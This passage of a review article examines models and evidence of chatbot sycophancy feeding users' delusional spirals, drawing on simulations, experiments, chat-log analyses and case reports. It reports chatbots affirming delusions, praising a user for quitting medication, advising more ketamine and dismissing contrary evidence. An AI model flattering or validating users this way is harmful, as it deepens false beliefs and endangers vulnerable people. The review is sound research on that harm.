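Half of undecided users still end up certain of the falsehood with the sampling bot, but they take longer. Users who start at 50% take about 59 rounds on average to reach 99% confidence in either answer, compared with about 17 with the original bot at π = 1. By round 100, about 44% of undecided users would have reached 99% confidence in the falsehood with the sampling bot.

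The danger of occasional flattery doesn't survive so well. Batista and Griffiths' bot has no sycophancy rate, since every reply follows the user's hypothesis, but it is easy to mix its replies with impartial ones:

| Sycophancy rate (π) | Tipping point, most supportive claim | Tipping point, sampled claim | Chance of a catastrophic spiral, most supportive claim | Chance of a catastrophic spiral, sampled claim |
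|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27% | none | 17% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | none | 31% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 47.5% | 37.5% | 44% | 36% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

These calculations assume an undecided naive user and a conversation of unlimited length. A sampling bot has a tipping point only if it flatters in more than half its replies, compared with one in six for the original bot. The danger of a 30% sycophancy rate therefore depends heavily on how one-sided each flattering reply is, which the rate alone doesn't measure.

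### A sycophancy rate that rises

Paul Gallacher's preprint *When sycophancy becomes endogenous* (2026) drops the assumption that the chatbot's rate of sycophancy is fixed. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, describe it as an extension of the original model in which sycophancy changes with the user's satisfaction. According to them, Gallacher finds that this additional feedback speeds up the spiral and that sycophancy can arise from the interaction itself.

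In the original model, a rising rate would probably make things worse because it raises the tipping point. At π = 0.3, a naive user who is 30% confident that vaccines are safe is just above the tipping point, so the replies tend to lead her back to the truth. If her satisfaction raises π to 0.5, the tipping point moves to 40% and the replies start to lead her away from the truth, even though her belief hasn't changed.

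The informed user might suffer more, because she assumes that π is constant. Suppose the bot begins honestly. She voices each view four times, and the bot contradicts her twice for each view. If it then starts to flatter her constantly and she says twelve times that vaccines are dangerous, her calculated confidence that they are is about 81%. Without the honest start, it would be just under 60%. The early contradictions persuade her that the bot is reliable, and she still counts them in its favor after it has changed.

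Satisfaction could raise the rate within a conversation, or more slowly through training on users' ratings. Shapira and colleagues propose a change to training that would block the slower route. The change stops training from increasing agreement with the user's stance, and otherwise keeps the chatbot as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. Any sycophancy the chatbot had before this training would remain.

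### A user whose belief fades

Ghosh and colleagues' earlier model, from June 2026, replaces the rounds of conversation with a belief that changes continuously. Let L be the user's log odds on the delusional view, so that L = 0 is indecision. Its rate of change is

dL/dt = aL − r₂eᴸ + r₁e⁻ᴸ − r₂ + r₁

The term aL represents the chatbot's feedback, which increases with the user's conviction. The coefficient a is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes her and how much she loves flattery. The other terms describe how her belief would change without the chatbot. She would drift towards the delusion at the rate r₁ and away from it at the rate r₂, and settle at a probability of r₁/(r₁ + r₂).

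If the two rates have the same value r, the equation simplifies to dL/dt = aL − 2r sinh L. Near L = 0, where she is undecided, sinh L is almost equal to L, so if a is greater than 2r, the feedback is stronger than her tendency to return to the middle, and even the smallest lean grows. Further out, sinh L grows much faster than L, so that tendency increases until it balances the feedback and her lean stops growing. There are therefore two stable states, one on each side of the middle.

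Users therefore still split into two camps, as in Chandra and colleagues' model, but they do not become certain. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, twice the threshold, the stable states are at about 90% confidence in one view or the other. Keeping a user at 99% would require a to be about 10.8.

Below the threshold, the user does not update her belief as a Bayesian would, although Ghosh and colleagues write that she "acts as a rational Bayesian integrator". When she hears nothing new, her belief drifts back to its resting point, whereas a Bayesian's would stay the same. She also doesn't consider how much more probable a reply would be if vaccines were dangerous than if they were safe. The equation may describe some real people better than Bayes' rule does, but it can't show what happens to an ideal reasoner.

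In the model, outside evidence is a steady push towards reality plus random noise. The push equals the average authenticity of the sources (μ) times the weight the user gives them (kₛ). Ghosh and colleagues find that enough outside evidence removes the delusional state. With r = 0.5, a = 2 and no noise, the push must exceed about 0.9 to do this. A push of 0.5 would only lower a deluded user's confidence from 90% to about 87%, where it would stay however long the push lasted. Once a stronger push had led her to favour reality, she would continue to do so even after it stopped.

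The model also gives a different result for a chatbot that can state only true facts. Ghosh and colleagues represent cherry-picking by making the evidence follow the user's belief (μ = −bL, where b is the degree of selection), which turns the evidence into more feedback and raises a to a + kₛb. In the original simulations, the ban on lying protected naive users considerably because the bot had only two data points to choose from. This model instead assumes an unlimited supply of convenient facts, which may be more realistic when a chatbot has a search engine and the topic is a well-documented controversy.

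Ghosh and colleagues suggest testing a bot for sycophancy by starting several separate conversations undecided but leaning slightly to one side, and checking whether the bot's evidence conflicts across them. An impartial bot also reports mixed data, so conflict would suggest sycophancy only if the evidence changed sides with the user's lean.

### Other people in the loop

Konigsberg keeps the original conversation and adds a second one, in which the user talks to a friend who trusts her. The user reports data points at the frequencies she now believes are correct, and the friend updates on them. In the simulations, informed users were hardly ever deluded, yet they distorted the friend's belief 85% to 95% as much as naive users did. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the user but not the people around her, because a moderate bias raises no suspicion.

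But the friend in this model never suspects anyone, however extreme, so that explanation can't account for the numbers. A simpler explanation is that Konigsberg measures distortion by comparison with a friend whose informant had talked to an impartial bot. At π = 1, half of the naive users are certain of the truth and half are certain of the falsehood, while informed users stay near 50% confidence. Both groups' reports favour the truth 50% of the time on average, compared with 60% for someone who had learned the truth from an impartial bot. The informed user mostly passes on her ignorance, which harms the friend, but less than a concealed delusion would.

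*Teacher Knows It Best* puts the fading user into a social network. Each ordinary member talks to a chatbot, and her beliefs also move towards her neighbours' in proportion to the difference in log odds. A few well-connected members, the "teachers", ignore their neighbours and become steadily more certain of reality. In simulated networks of 1,000 people, the average belief recovered from delusion only when the network included teachers.

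The set-up nearly guarantees this recovery, because the teachers' certainty and pull both grow without limit. In the runs with the default speed, their odds on reality grow by a factor of about 22,000 every 50 units of time. The model is therefore more informative about how long a rescue takes than about whether one would work.

Ghosh and colleagues also ask how best to use a limited budget, which they define as the teachers' share of the network's connections times the teachers' learning speed. They recommend a few fast learners over many slow ones. Their derivation supports this only if the teachers start out more deluded than the average member is when the network tips. If the teachers know the truth from the start, the same formula generally favours having more of them. Ghosh and colleagues describe the rule as independent of the network's density and how strongly people conform, but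 the belief at which the network tips depends on both.

### A population that teaches its own adviser

In the models so far, one user's beliefs don't affect what the chatbot tells other users. Qiu and colleagues' lock-in hypothesis is that they do, because companies train new versions on data from people whom earlier versions have influenced. "Lock-in" means that a belief becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge. As described earlier, each person in their model counts her own opinion twice when the shared adviser repeats it to her.

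One model has a proven sharp threshold for converging on the truth. Suppose N − 1 people consult one adviser. The adviser gives their stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and they give the adviser's confidence a weight of λ₂. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the probability of converging on the truth is zero. This appears much worse than the original result, in which half of users avoid delusional spiraling even when the chatbot always flatters them.

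However, the people in this model are estimating a number, and any final value other than the exact truth counts as false. The theorem doesn't give the size of their error. For one adviser and a hundred people, with equal trust in both directions and a loop 10% above the threshold, a rough calculation puts the typical error at only about a fiftieth of the error in a single measurement. The error is this small because the final value averages the early measurements of a hundred people. They end up far too confident in a nearly correct answer. Lock-in does serious harm only if something else also goes wrong, such as a bias that the early measurements share.

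Qiu and colleagues' simulations with language models produced larger errors of judgment, if they count as errors. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on questions from a debating forum, such as whether population decline benefits the young, and repeatedly consulted another copy that summarised the group's views. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme or the other. It is hard to know how much of this convergence comes from the feedback loop and how much from the way GPT-4.1-Nano summarises opinions.

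Qiu and colleagues also looked for evidence of the loop in WildChat, a public dataset, using about 838,000 conversations held over a year on a ChatGPT mirror site. If updates feed people's opinions back to them, the variety of ideas in users' messages should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, which covered moral, political and religious concepts, this happened at all three updates they could examine. Over the longer term, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. In a comparison that followed individual heavy users, all six estimates pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

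### Where the predictions differ

In all of these models, the chatbot's reply depends on what people already believe and then strengthens it. None of them requires the chatbot to have a view of its own to promote. Small early differences can determine what a person or a population ends up believing. Because the models share this pattern, finding it in real users would support the general idea of a feedback loop but wouldn't show which model is right.

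Measuring the average opinion of a group that already leans one way would be more informative. Batista and Griffiths' theory predicts that this average stays the same while individual opinions move apart. With Chandra and colleagues' bot at π = 1, a group that starts at 60% would average about 68% after five replies, a difference that an experiment could detect. In ordinary advice, any such drift may be small. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared the choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions, and reports an estimate that talking to a chatbot changed the gap between them by only 0.05 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect.

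The Bayesian user and the one whose belief fades should behave differently after they stop using the chatbot. The Bayesian should be as confident a month later as on the day she stopped, and small pieces of contrary evidence should add up until she changes her mind. Ghosh and colleagues' user should drift back by herself once the flattery stops, but while it continues, weak evidence should hardly move her. Mehta and colleagues fitted a model with fading influence to real chats, and estimated that the effect of a delusional chatbot message on what the user writes halves in about 0.8 of her turns. This is some evidence for fading, although people may stop mentioning a belief they still hold.

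Finally, separate sycophantic advisers should drive users apart, each towards her own first guess, while a shared adviser that learns from everyone should make users more alike. Both could happen, with opinions spreading out while one version is in use and narrowing when the next arrives. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same people's beliefs across several updates, not only the variety of their messages.

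## Experiments with people

Researchers have tested parts of the model on people, but no published experiment seems to have repeated the full conversation that Chandra and colleagues simulated. Researchers have compared how sure people become with agreeable chatbots and with other kinds, and have looked at whether people notice the agreement and whether a warning helps. A full test would need a question with a known answer, a chatbot with a fixed sycophancy rate, and a record of each person's belief after every reply.

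### A number puzzle with five chatbots

Batista and Griffiths ran the closest test, to check their own theory of a bot that draws its examples from the user's hypothesis. They adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The 557 participants, recruited online, saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was only that all three numbers must be even, but 2-4-6 can easily lead people to guess a narrower one, such as even numbers that go up by two.

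Each participant played three rounds with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In every round she saw three numbers, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely her guess was to be right. Everyone started with 2-4-6, so the chatbot supplied only two new examples between the first rating and the last. The confirming chatbot chose examples that fitted her guess, such as 8-10-12. The disconfirming one chose examples that did not fit her guess but obeyed the rule, such as 2-8-14. The random one took even numbers from a fixed list, regardless of her guess. The default chatbot had no instructions about choosing examples.

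| Chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming examples | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming examples | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Confirming examples made people more confident without helping them find the rule, as the theory predicts. Among participants who never found it, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the confirming one, even without instructions to confirm anything. The evidence for differences in how often people found the rule is weaker than the evidence for differences in confidence. Only the random chatbot had a clearly higher discovery rate than the others, and the gap between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots could be due to chance.

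The confirming chatbot gave only examples that obeyed the true rule, which makes it close to Chandra and colleagues' factual sycophant. That bot had only two data points to choose from and often found nothing that suited the user, whereas the confirming chatbot could always find something. If someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two", many true examples fit, and the chatbot can keep supplying them. The experiment therefore supports the suspicion that a truthful chatbot is much less safe when it has many facts to choose from.

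How much an example like 8-10-12 should count depends on how a person thinks the chatbot chose it. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 100. There are 125,000 ways to choose three even numbers in order, allowing repeats, and only 48 of them go up in steps of two. Someone who thinks the chatbot picks at random from all the examples that obey the rule should consider 8-10-12 about 2,600 times more probable under the narrow rule than under the true one. If she knows that the chatbot picks examples to fit her guess, she would expect to see 8-10-12 under either rule, so it isn't evidence for either. Treating such an example as a random pick is the same mistake the naive user makes, but with a likelihood ratio far larger than 1.5.

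By that standard a rise of 9.5 points is small, though participants who began with high confidence had little room to become more confident. Batista and Griffiths report no measure of how participants thought the chatbot chose its examples. The rise could come from a Bayesian update on a false assumption, ordinary confirmation bias, or people believing that a chatbot would have told them if they were wrong.

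The large fall in confidence with random examples should also be interpreted cautiously, because participants rated whatever guess they held at the time, so the two ratings often concern different guesses. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user who loses confidence in one answer gains it in the other. In the puzzle, a participant can lose confidence in every rule she can think of, and about 70% of the people who saw random examples never found the right one. A single counterexample can also refute a guess in the puzzle, whereas an opposing claim in the model only divides the user's odds by 1.5. Honest evidence is rarely that decisive on the subjects people discuss with chatbots for weeks.

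Participants also dropped out at different rates. Of those shown random examples, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, perhaps because the puzzle had become frustrating, compared with 1.8% of those shown confirming ones. This can't explain the main contrast, because the average change with random examples would still have been about −46 points even if everyone who left had gained 9.5. The low stakes are a bigger worry. Half of the participants finished within 5.4 minutes, the pay was $1.10, and nobody had a prior opinion about the rule. Batista and Griffiths say they don't know whether the results would hold for political or social beliefs.

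### Personal conflicts and political opinions

Two groups of researchers have studied subjects that people care about more. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes two experiments in detail. In one, 804 people read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They imagined themselves as the narrator and saw a chatbot's reply that either took his side or criticised him. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds.

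After the live chat, people rated how much they were in the right on a seven-point scale, and those who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher than those who had talked to the other version. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Both effects were larger for the imagined disputes, at about two points for being in the right and one and a half for willingness to make repairs.

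These numbers are hard to interpret because Cheng and colleagues told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may come from criticism that made people doubt themselves rather than flattery that made them surer. The results show that what a chatbot says about a quarrel affects how people judge it. But neither of the preprint's experiments had a group without a chatbot reply, and participants rated how right they were only at the end, so the results don't show that anyone became more convinced than they were at the start.

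Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, measured people's opinions before and after they talked with a chatbot, in three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group talked to a version that validated their view of gun control, another to a version that questioned it, and a third to the ordinary chatbot. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

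Across the experiments, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased, which is close to what the naive user assumes. But they considered the disagreeable ones highly biased, whereas the naive user trusts a reply equally whether it supports or contradicts her.

The third experiment separated praise from evidence. Some chatbots offered facts on one side of the issue, and others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. This is fairly good support for Chandra and colleagues' decision to leave praise out of their model. Batista and Griffiths' fifth chatbot provides similar evidence. They told it to make participants feel intelligent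 and correct, and 11.8% of the people who talked to it found the rule, no fewer than with the unprompted version. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that a warmer, more personal tone affected what people thought of the chatbot but not how they judged the imagined disputes.

### When advice pulls people back

A broader experiment found that an ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of thirty, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to the decision.

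One estimate from this experiment, quoted earlier, was close to zero, but in the main result the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. It did so even though it was sycophantic, giving about 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% had expected the gap to widen.

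The naive user would have behaved as those researchers expected. If she heard 62 arguments for her view and 38 against it, and weighted them all equally, she would become more confident in it. A user who knew she was talking to a factual sycophant would give the opposing arguments more weight. Under the likelihood ratios calculated earlier for that bot at π = 1, the 38 opposing arguments would outweigh the 62 supporting ones.

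The participants may not have reasoned like this. They had presumably already thought of some arguments for their own side, so the opposing ones could have mattered more because they were new. Conlon and Schwardmann favour this kind of explanation, in which the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

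Sycophancy still had the effect that the model predicts. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less than the ordinary one did, and people who used it ended up about as far apart as people who had no chat. The experiment contradicts the assumption that a typical chatbot is sycophantic enough for its flattery to outweigh its other effects. The decisions also differed from a delusional spiral, because people made each one after a single conversation and then moved on.

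Real chatbots may also have leanings, which the simulated sycophant doesn't. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) assigned 616 people in Britain either to a spoken conversation with GPT-4o about feminism, lasting about sixteen turns, or to a control group who recorded their views alone. People's opinions shifted towards feminism even when the researchers gave the chatbot no position to defend. If flattery had been the main influence, supporters and opponents of feminism should have moved further apart.

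Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and opinion change. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly every conversation counted as sycophantic, which left little variation to study. Their definition of sycophancy also included chatbots that disagreed with the user but softened the disagreement until it was barely noticeable. Chandra and colleagues' bot never does this when it is flattering the user.

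### Belief over many rounds

Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Rathje and colleagues tracked anyone's belief through a long conversation. Cheng and colleagues collected one set of ratings at the end of an eight-round live chat, and Rathje and colleagues took one measurement before a short chat and one after it. Ratings like these can't show whether the effect of agreement compounds. A person who ends up more certain may have gone through the feedback loop several times, stating her view more firmly after each reply, or the first reply may have persuaded her and the others added nothing.

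Fairly short conversations would be enough to tell the difference. Eight agreeing replies would take the naive user from 50% to 96% confidence, so an experiment of that length could trace the curve if it recorded participants' confidence after each reply. The closest published experiment with a sycophantic chatbot seems to be Batista and Griffiths', which collected three ratings.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) comes closer in method. Its participants repeatedly reported their beliefs during conversations of two to ten turns, held between January and May 2026. But the chatbot had a fixed aim, to persuade them, so the part of the loop in which the chatbot follows the user still lacks a direct test.

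### Do people notice?

The informed user suspects flattery from the start, but many real people don't notice it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with the help of a highly sycophantic chatbot and one with a chatbot that corrected their mistakes. The students achieved on average about 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one. Quizzes before and after showed that the corrective chatbot also weakened their mistaken beliefs about the programs, while the sycophantic one did not.

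Yet 17 of the 24 students didn't notice the sycophancy. Twelve saw no difference between the chatbots, and five attributed the difference to something else, such as formatting or tone. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought he had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because he had asked it uninformed questions. Another student dismissed a correct warning about his program and then judged the chatbot unreliable for giving it, which no simulated user would do. The study was small, each session lasted about fifteen minutes, and the researchers designed the two chatbots to differ as much as possible when a student was mistaken.

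People may find outright falsehoods easier to detect. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) tested 100 people, some of whom used a chatbot that agreed with claims it had reason to recognise as false. Those users trusted it only 58% of the time during the task and said afterwards that they trusted it less. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, the informed user similarly copes better with a bot that invents its data than with one that selects true data.

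A chatbot's tone can also reveal its sycophancy. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or stayed balanced, and that either praised them or kept a neutral tone. When the chatbot praised people, it seemed less authentic if it adopted their opinion than if it stayed balanced (3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale). With a neutral tone, it seemed more authentic if it adopted their opinion (4.09 against 3.71). People who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more. One man whose chatbot had agreed with him in a neutral tone thought he had earned its agreement, saying "I think I was making good points".

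The simulated sycophant never praises the user, so it resembles the version that people suspected least. A chatbot that gushes may distort users' beliefs less than one that agrees in a measured tone, at least among people who dislike gushing.

Sun and Wang found no significant overall change in attitudes to self-driving cars, but opposite shifts among supporters and opponents would cancel out in that average. When the chatbots used a neutral tone, 72.9% of people who talked to the agreeing chatbot kept or strengthened their original attitude, compared with 57.1% of those who talked to the balanced one. This is weak evidence of reinforcement because both figures include people whose attitudes didn't change.

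### Do warnings help?

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a warning. Its 2,610 participants discussed a real personal conflict for eight turns with a chatbot that always took their side. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also said that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

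The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less and consider it less objective, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw the warnings were about as sure they were in the right, and about as unwilling to make amends, as people who saw no label. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

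A warning could still have a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be worth having, and their margins of error for how right people felt include effects of up to about 0.2. Everyone in the experiment also talked to the same sycophantic chatbot, so the results can't show how much influence a warning could have removed. Still, nothing in the results resembles the simulations, where suspicion prevented nearly all spirals.

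One reason may be that the banner told people much less than the informed user knows. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other possible reasons. People may believe that flattery works on others but not on themselves, or flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the warnings didn't reduce.

The content of the replies may be another reason. In the model, a reply is a report that the user can't check, so its effect on her depends entirely on how much she trusts the bot. A chatbot discussing a quarrel gives reasons, such as that the user was tired or that her friend had let her down before. She can judge these for herself, and a good excuse is still good if the chatbot is flattering her. To allow for the flattery, she would have to remember that the chatbot had left out the reasons on the other side, and a general warning may not prompt her to look for them.

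Fortune (2026) quotes Dan Jurafsky, a researcher on both Cheng and colleagues' study and the warning trial, as saying that users are unaware that sycophancy makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". According to Fortune, he thinks sycophancy affects users even when they recognise it. The evidence on whether users recognise sycophancy is mixed, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated the sycophantic and critical chatbots as about equally objective.

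### People who welcome flattery

The informed user discounts agreement because she wants only to learn the truth. Real people may want other things from a conversation. In Cheng and colleagues' preprint, participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were about 13% more willing to use that chatbot again, although the other chatbot condemned them. This preference seems to have limits, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

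Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people, all under 30, about pairs of written replies. One reply in each pair contained a manipulative technique, such as flattery, product promotion or false claims of expertise. Across all eleven techniques, participants who recognised the manipulation still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of 310 cases. For excessive flattery, the figure was 8 of 25. Those proportions are rough, because the paper reports elsewhere that only 17 people recognised the flattery.

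One participant described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Another said that she didn't entirely believe a chatbot's generous estimate of her IQ but liked having the number. She seems to have discounted the estimate, so enjoying it would do no harm in Chandra and colleagues' model. A third participant was more vulnerable. She found it heart-warming when a chatbot praised a user for giving up medication, and felt deceived only after reading the more cautious reply beside it. Someone using a chatbot at home would not have a second reply for comparison.

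## Records of real conversations and tests of current chatbots

Evidence about real delusional spirals comes from chats saved by people who went through one, and from tests in which researchers send chatbots the kind of messages such people write. None of these researchers tried to make anyone delusional, which would have been unethical.

### Torres, Brooks and the case counts

Chandra and colleagues open their paper with Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe and had to unplug his mind to escape. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut off contact with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that both men kept talking to their chatbots after they began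 to suspect they were being flattered. Brooks now helps moderate the Human Line, a support group that has about 200 members according to Michigan Public (2026), including friends and relatives of people who spiraled.

These cases show that suspicion doesn't always stop a spiral, but they don't establish what started the spirals. Torres was taking ketamine, which can by itself make the world seem unreal, and nobody knows how he would have fared with a chatbot that disagreed with him.

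Medical case reports have the same weakness. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He used ChatGPT heavily while writing his master's thesis, then began asking it for personal advice. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania and became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job. The timing fits a feedback loop, but mania often first appears at that age and makes people talk, write and plan more, so his heavy chatbot use could have been an early symptom as well as a cause.

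The Human Line Project, the organisation behind the support group, has collected the most cases. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300. The highest published count seems to be 414, probably from the spring of 2026 or later, which Audience Intelligence attributes to a BBC investigation. Irish Tech News quotes a Guardian article of 26 March 2026 as reporting that the cases came from 22 countries and included 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations.

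None of these figures is a rate, because nobody has counted the users who had similar conversations and came to no harm. The group's count also rises with publicity, since people come forward when they hear about the group. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) lists earlier psychotic or mood disorders, stimulant use, isolation and lost sleep among the documented vulnerabilities, but also mentions people with no psychiatric history. Those cases fit Chandra and colleagues' claim that a spiral doesn't require an existing illness, although a person without a diagnosis may still be vulnerable.

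### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyzes chat logs donated by nineteen people or their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. The Logic reports that the Human Line Project referred twelve of the nineteen. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion. They drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain and had a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, apply them to every message. Human raters checked 560 of the model's decisions and agreed with 78% of them.

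| What the message does | Share of messages, average participant | Flagged messages that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or her ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

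The last column matters because some of these codes are hard to apply. Raters confirmed fewer than a third of the messages that Gemini had flagged for grand significance, so the 37.5% quoted earlier is probably much too high. The figure for affirmation is more reliable. The paper puts the share of chatbot messages showing at least one kind of sycophancy at more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another.

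These users clearly received a lot of agreement, consistent with the model's assumption. But the logs include no comparison group, and GPT-4o may have affirmed millions of other people just as often without deluding them. To show that affirmation caused the delusions, researchers would need chats from similar people who used the same chatbot and did not become delusional.

The median conversation in the logs had 14 messages, or about seven replies, compared with a hundred rounds in the simulation. Seven replies are too few to take even the naive user from indecision to 99% confidence. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages. A real spiral must therefore either build up across many conversations or happen in a few very long ones. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages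 at the same relative point. Romantic messages might prolong conversations, or they might be more common among people who would have talked for a long time anyway.

Unlike the simulated user, real users can also bring in outside evidence. One participant showed the chatbot articles, and accounts from people they knew, that cast doubt on AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and later persuaded the participant that discovering AI sentience had put them in danger. Outside evidence can't correct a belief if the user relies on the chatbot to judge that evidence.

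### Who influences whom

A high rate of agreement is compatible with a simpler story, in which the user becomes deluded for other reasons and the chatbot just echoes her. Mehta and colleagues tested this with nearly the same set of logs. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, and fitted a statistical model in which every such message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades from turn to turn. The influence can take four routes:

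| Influence | Initial strength (log odds) | Turns until it halves | Average accumulated influence (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot ("mirroring") | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user ("reinforcement") | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on herself ("entrenchment") | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself ("self-consistency") | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user has a strong effect on the chatbot, but it fades so fast that after about two turns the chatbot's effect on her is larger. The chatbot's effect on itself averages 1.09, so its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion.

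To test for a loop, Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model and fitted it again. Their test statistic changed by 2,988, when it should have changed by about 3 if there were no such influence. This is very strong evidence that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's. However, including the influence improved the overall log-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts the messages, by only about 1%. With about 181,000 user messages, even a modest improvement will change the test statistic by a large amount.

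One message can also predict another without causing it. If a user is awake late at night and becoming manic, her messages and the chatbot's may both grow stranger even if the chatbot isn't making hers worse. The labels are based only on what people wrote, so a user who half doubts a delusion can be counted as endorsing it.

With those reservations, this is the best evidence that the loop exists outside a simulation. Mirroring and reinforcement correspond to two of its links. In the simulation, the bot follows the user's statement, and the user then updates on its reply. Mehta and colleagues conclude that self-consistency matters more than either, and that public discussion has overstated the role of sycophancy. The second conclusion may go too far. If a user announces that she has discovered a new physics and then writes "go on" for ten turns, those later messages don't endorse anything.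 The statistical model would therefore attribute the chatbot's continued enthusiasm to its own earlier messages, although that enthusiasm might still be sycophantic.

### Measuring the sycophancy rate

Chandra and colleagues' estimate that π is 50% to 70% in leading models comes from SycEval, a test that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025. They asked chatbots questions with known answers, in mathematics and medicine, and then disputed the answers. Some rebuttals followed the chatbot's answer in the same conversation, and others were presented without any earlier answer. Across both kinds, the chatbots changed their answers in 58.2% of cases, from wrong to right in 43.5% and from right to wrong in 14.7%.

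The choice between these figures greatly changes the risk of a catastrophic spiral. For an undecided naive user in a conversation of unlimited length, the risk is 35% when π is 58.2% and about 6% when π is 14.7%. There is no tipping point at 14.7%, because π is below one in six.

However, neither figure is π. The larger one counts every change of answer as sycophancy, even when the user's objection was correct and an impartial chatbot should have changed its answer. The smaller one leaves out flattery that favours the truth, which π includes. It is also a share of all cases, including those where the first answer was already wrong. If half of the first answers were right, the chatbots abandoned about 29% of those right answers. And when a rebuttal follows the chatbot's answer, the chatbot has to retract that answer to agree, whereas the simulated user states her opinion first, so the bot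 has nothing to retract.

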